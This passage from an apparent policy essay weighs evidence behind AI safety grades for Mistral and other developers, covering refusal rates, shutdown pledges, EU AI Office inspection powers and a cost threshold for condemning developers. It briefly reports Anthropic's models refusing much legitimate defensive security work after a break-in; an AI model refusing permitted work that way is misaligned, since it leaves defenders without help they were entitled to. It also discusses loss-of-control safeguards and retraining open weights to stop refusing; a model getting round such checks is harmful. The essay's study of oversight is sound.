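Mistral has since published the kind of evidence a strong objection needs. On 6 October 2026 it previewed Large 4, its most capable model, and said that cybersecurity companies, other partners and state authorities would test the model before the weights came out. When Mistral released the weights later that month, it reported that Large 4 refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, the highest rate it had measured among open models. It used prompts from three existing benchmarks and gave results for four rival models, the best of which refused 94%.

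These results can't correct the July grade, because they concern a later model. They also cover only cyberattacks, and anyone who downloads the weights can train the model to stop refusing. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that Mistral trained the model for three more weeks after the preview, so some of the outside testers may have examined a less capable version than the one released. FLI should still give credit for the testing in its next edition.

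Mistral also signed the Paris Call for AI Safety in November, alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the signatories promised shutdown mechanisms and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the pledge lacks effective enforcement. Mistral could build such a mechanism for models on its own servers, but not for copies that other people have downloaded.

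Records would reverse the verdict on Mistral's practice if they showed that the company had tested its earlier models for biological and cyber capabilities before release and had a working rule for delaying a release when the results were bad. A framework written after July wouldn't be enough.

The AI Office could look for such records. According to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026), it has had the power since 2 August to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrections. But Lena warns that developers still partly define for themselves what counts as safe, and are not required to disclose decisions such as when to stop testing. The AI Office would therefore need to test the models as well as read Mistral's files.

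### Do six developers deserve an F for Existential Safety?

An F for Existential Safety is about a company's preparation for future AI, so it doesn't mean that the company's current products are about to escape its control. The claims about order, level and adequacy need to be judged separately.

The three leaders appear to be ahead of the other six. The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored higher only because of their research and their support for outside researchers, since its experts found "no explicit safety strategy" at any of them. Outsiders can check much of that research. Their lead would be in doubt if a second panel graded the same evidence without knowing the companies' names and put one of the six among the leaders. Because of the floor effect, we can't tell from the six Fs which of those companies is ahead.

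A developer with an F could probably get closer to a D+ by doing more of the research and outside support that earned the leaders their marks. For Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, where the experts found little engagement or no credible strategy, the F is good evidence that the company had publicly shown less than it could have. Meta's F is harder to interpret because Meta had taken some first steps. If an inspection found that one of these companies had monitoring and research comparable to OpenAI's, that would reverse the verdict on that company.

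The leaders' grades are weak evidence of carelessness. One expert called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate", which criticizes what the plan can achieve rather than the company's effort. SaferAI's peer ceiling can't show how much better the leaders could do, because no rival has the missing strategy for them to copy.

The low grades are correct about adequacy, because no developer has shown that it could control AI that exceeds human abilities. Stelling and colleagues describe the industry's safeguards against loss of control as "vastly underdeveloped" and say that companies mostly list open research directions instead. Both raters rely on public documents, so their findings aren't independent.

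Secrecy is also a less convincing explanation here than for Mistral's framework, because a company that had solved this problem could win over customers and regulators by letting experts test the solution without publishing the details. The verdict would change if a developer presented a safety case for a system more capable than its human overseers, and independent experts failed to break it even with a model they had trained to deceive. That would also show that the standard was attainable, making the other developers' low grades harder to excuse.

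### Which mistake would cost more?

How much evidence a decision needs depends on the harm each mistake would do. Let *E* be the cost of excusing a developer whose practice is poor, *C* the cost of condemning one whose practice is good, and *p* the probability that the practice is poor. Acting against the developer has the lower expected cost when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *E*)

A probability of poor practice above 20% is enough to condemn a developer if excusing a poor one would do four times as much harm as condemning a good one. If the harms are reversed, the threshold is 80%. A hospital can reasonably ask Mistral for its test records on modest evidence, because the request does little harm if the company is careful. A permanent ban from public contracts would need much stronger evidence. The odds of 8 to 1 (about 89%) would pass an 80% threshold, but the sceptic's 3 to 1 (75%) would not.

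Excusing a careless developer is a more serious mistake when its models have open weights, because nobody can withdraw an open model that turns out to be dangerous. Mistral's vice president of science, Pierre Stock, told Nolan that once weights are public "it's impossible to cut off access". He meant this as an advantage for customers, after a US export-control directive in June forced Anthropic to suspend two models for nearly three weeks.

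Wrongly condemning an open developer can make people less safe too. When Hugging Face's team responded to the July break-in, Anthropic's models refused much of the defensive work, so the team switched to an open model from Z.ai. If low grades had led buyers and regulators to drive such models off the market, the team would have had fewer ways to defend itself. Careful developers would also have less reason to pay for precautions if they expected an F anyway.

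An independent check before a developer publishes its weights would reduce the risk of both mistakes, and it might delay a careful company by only a few weeks.
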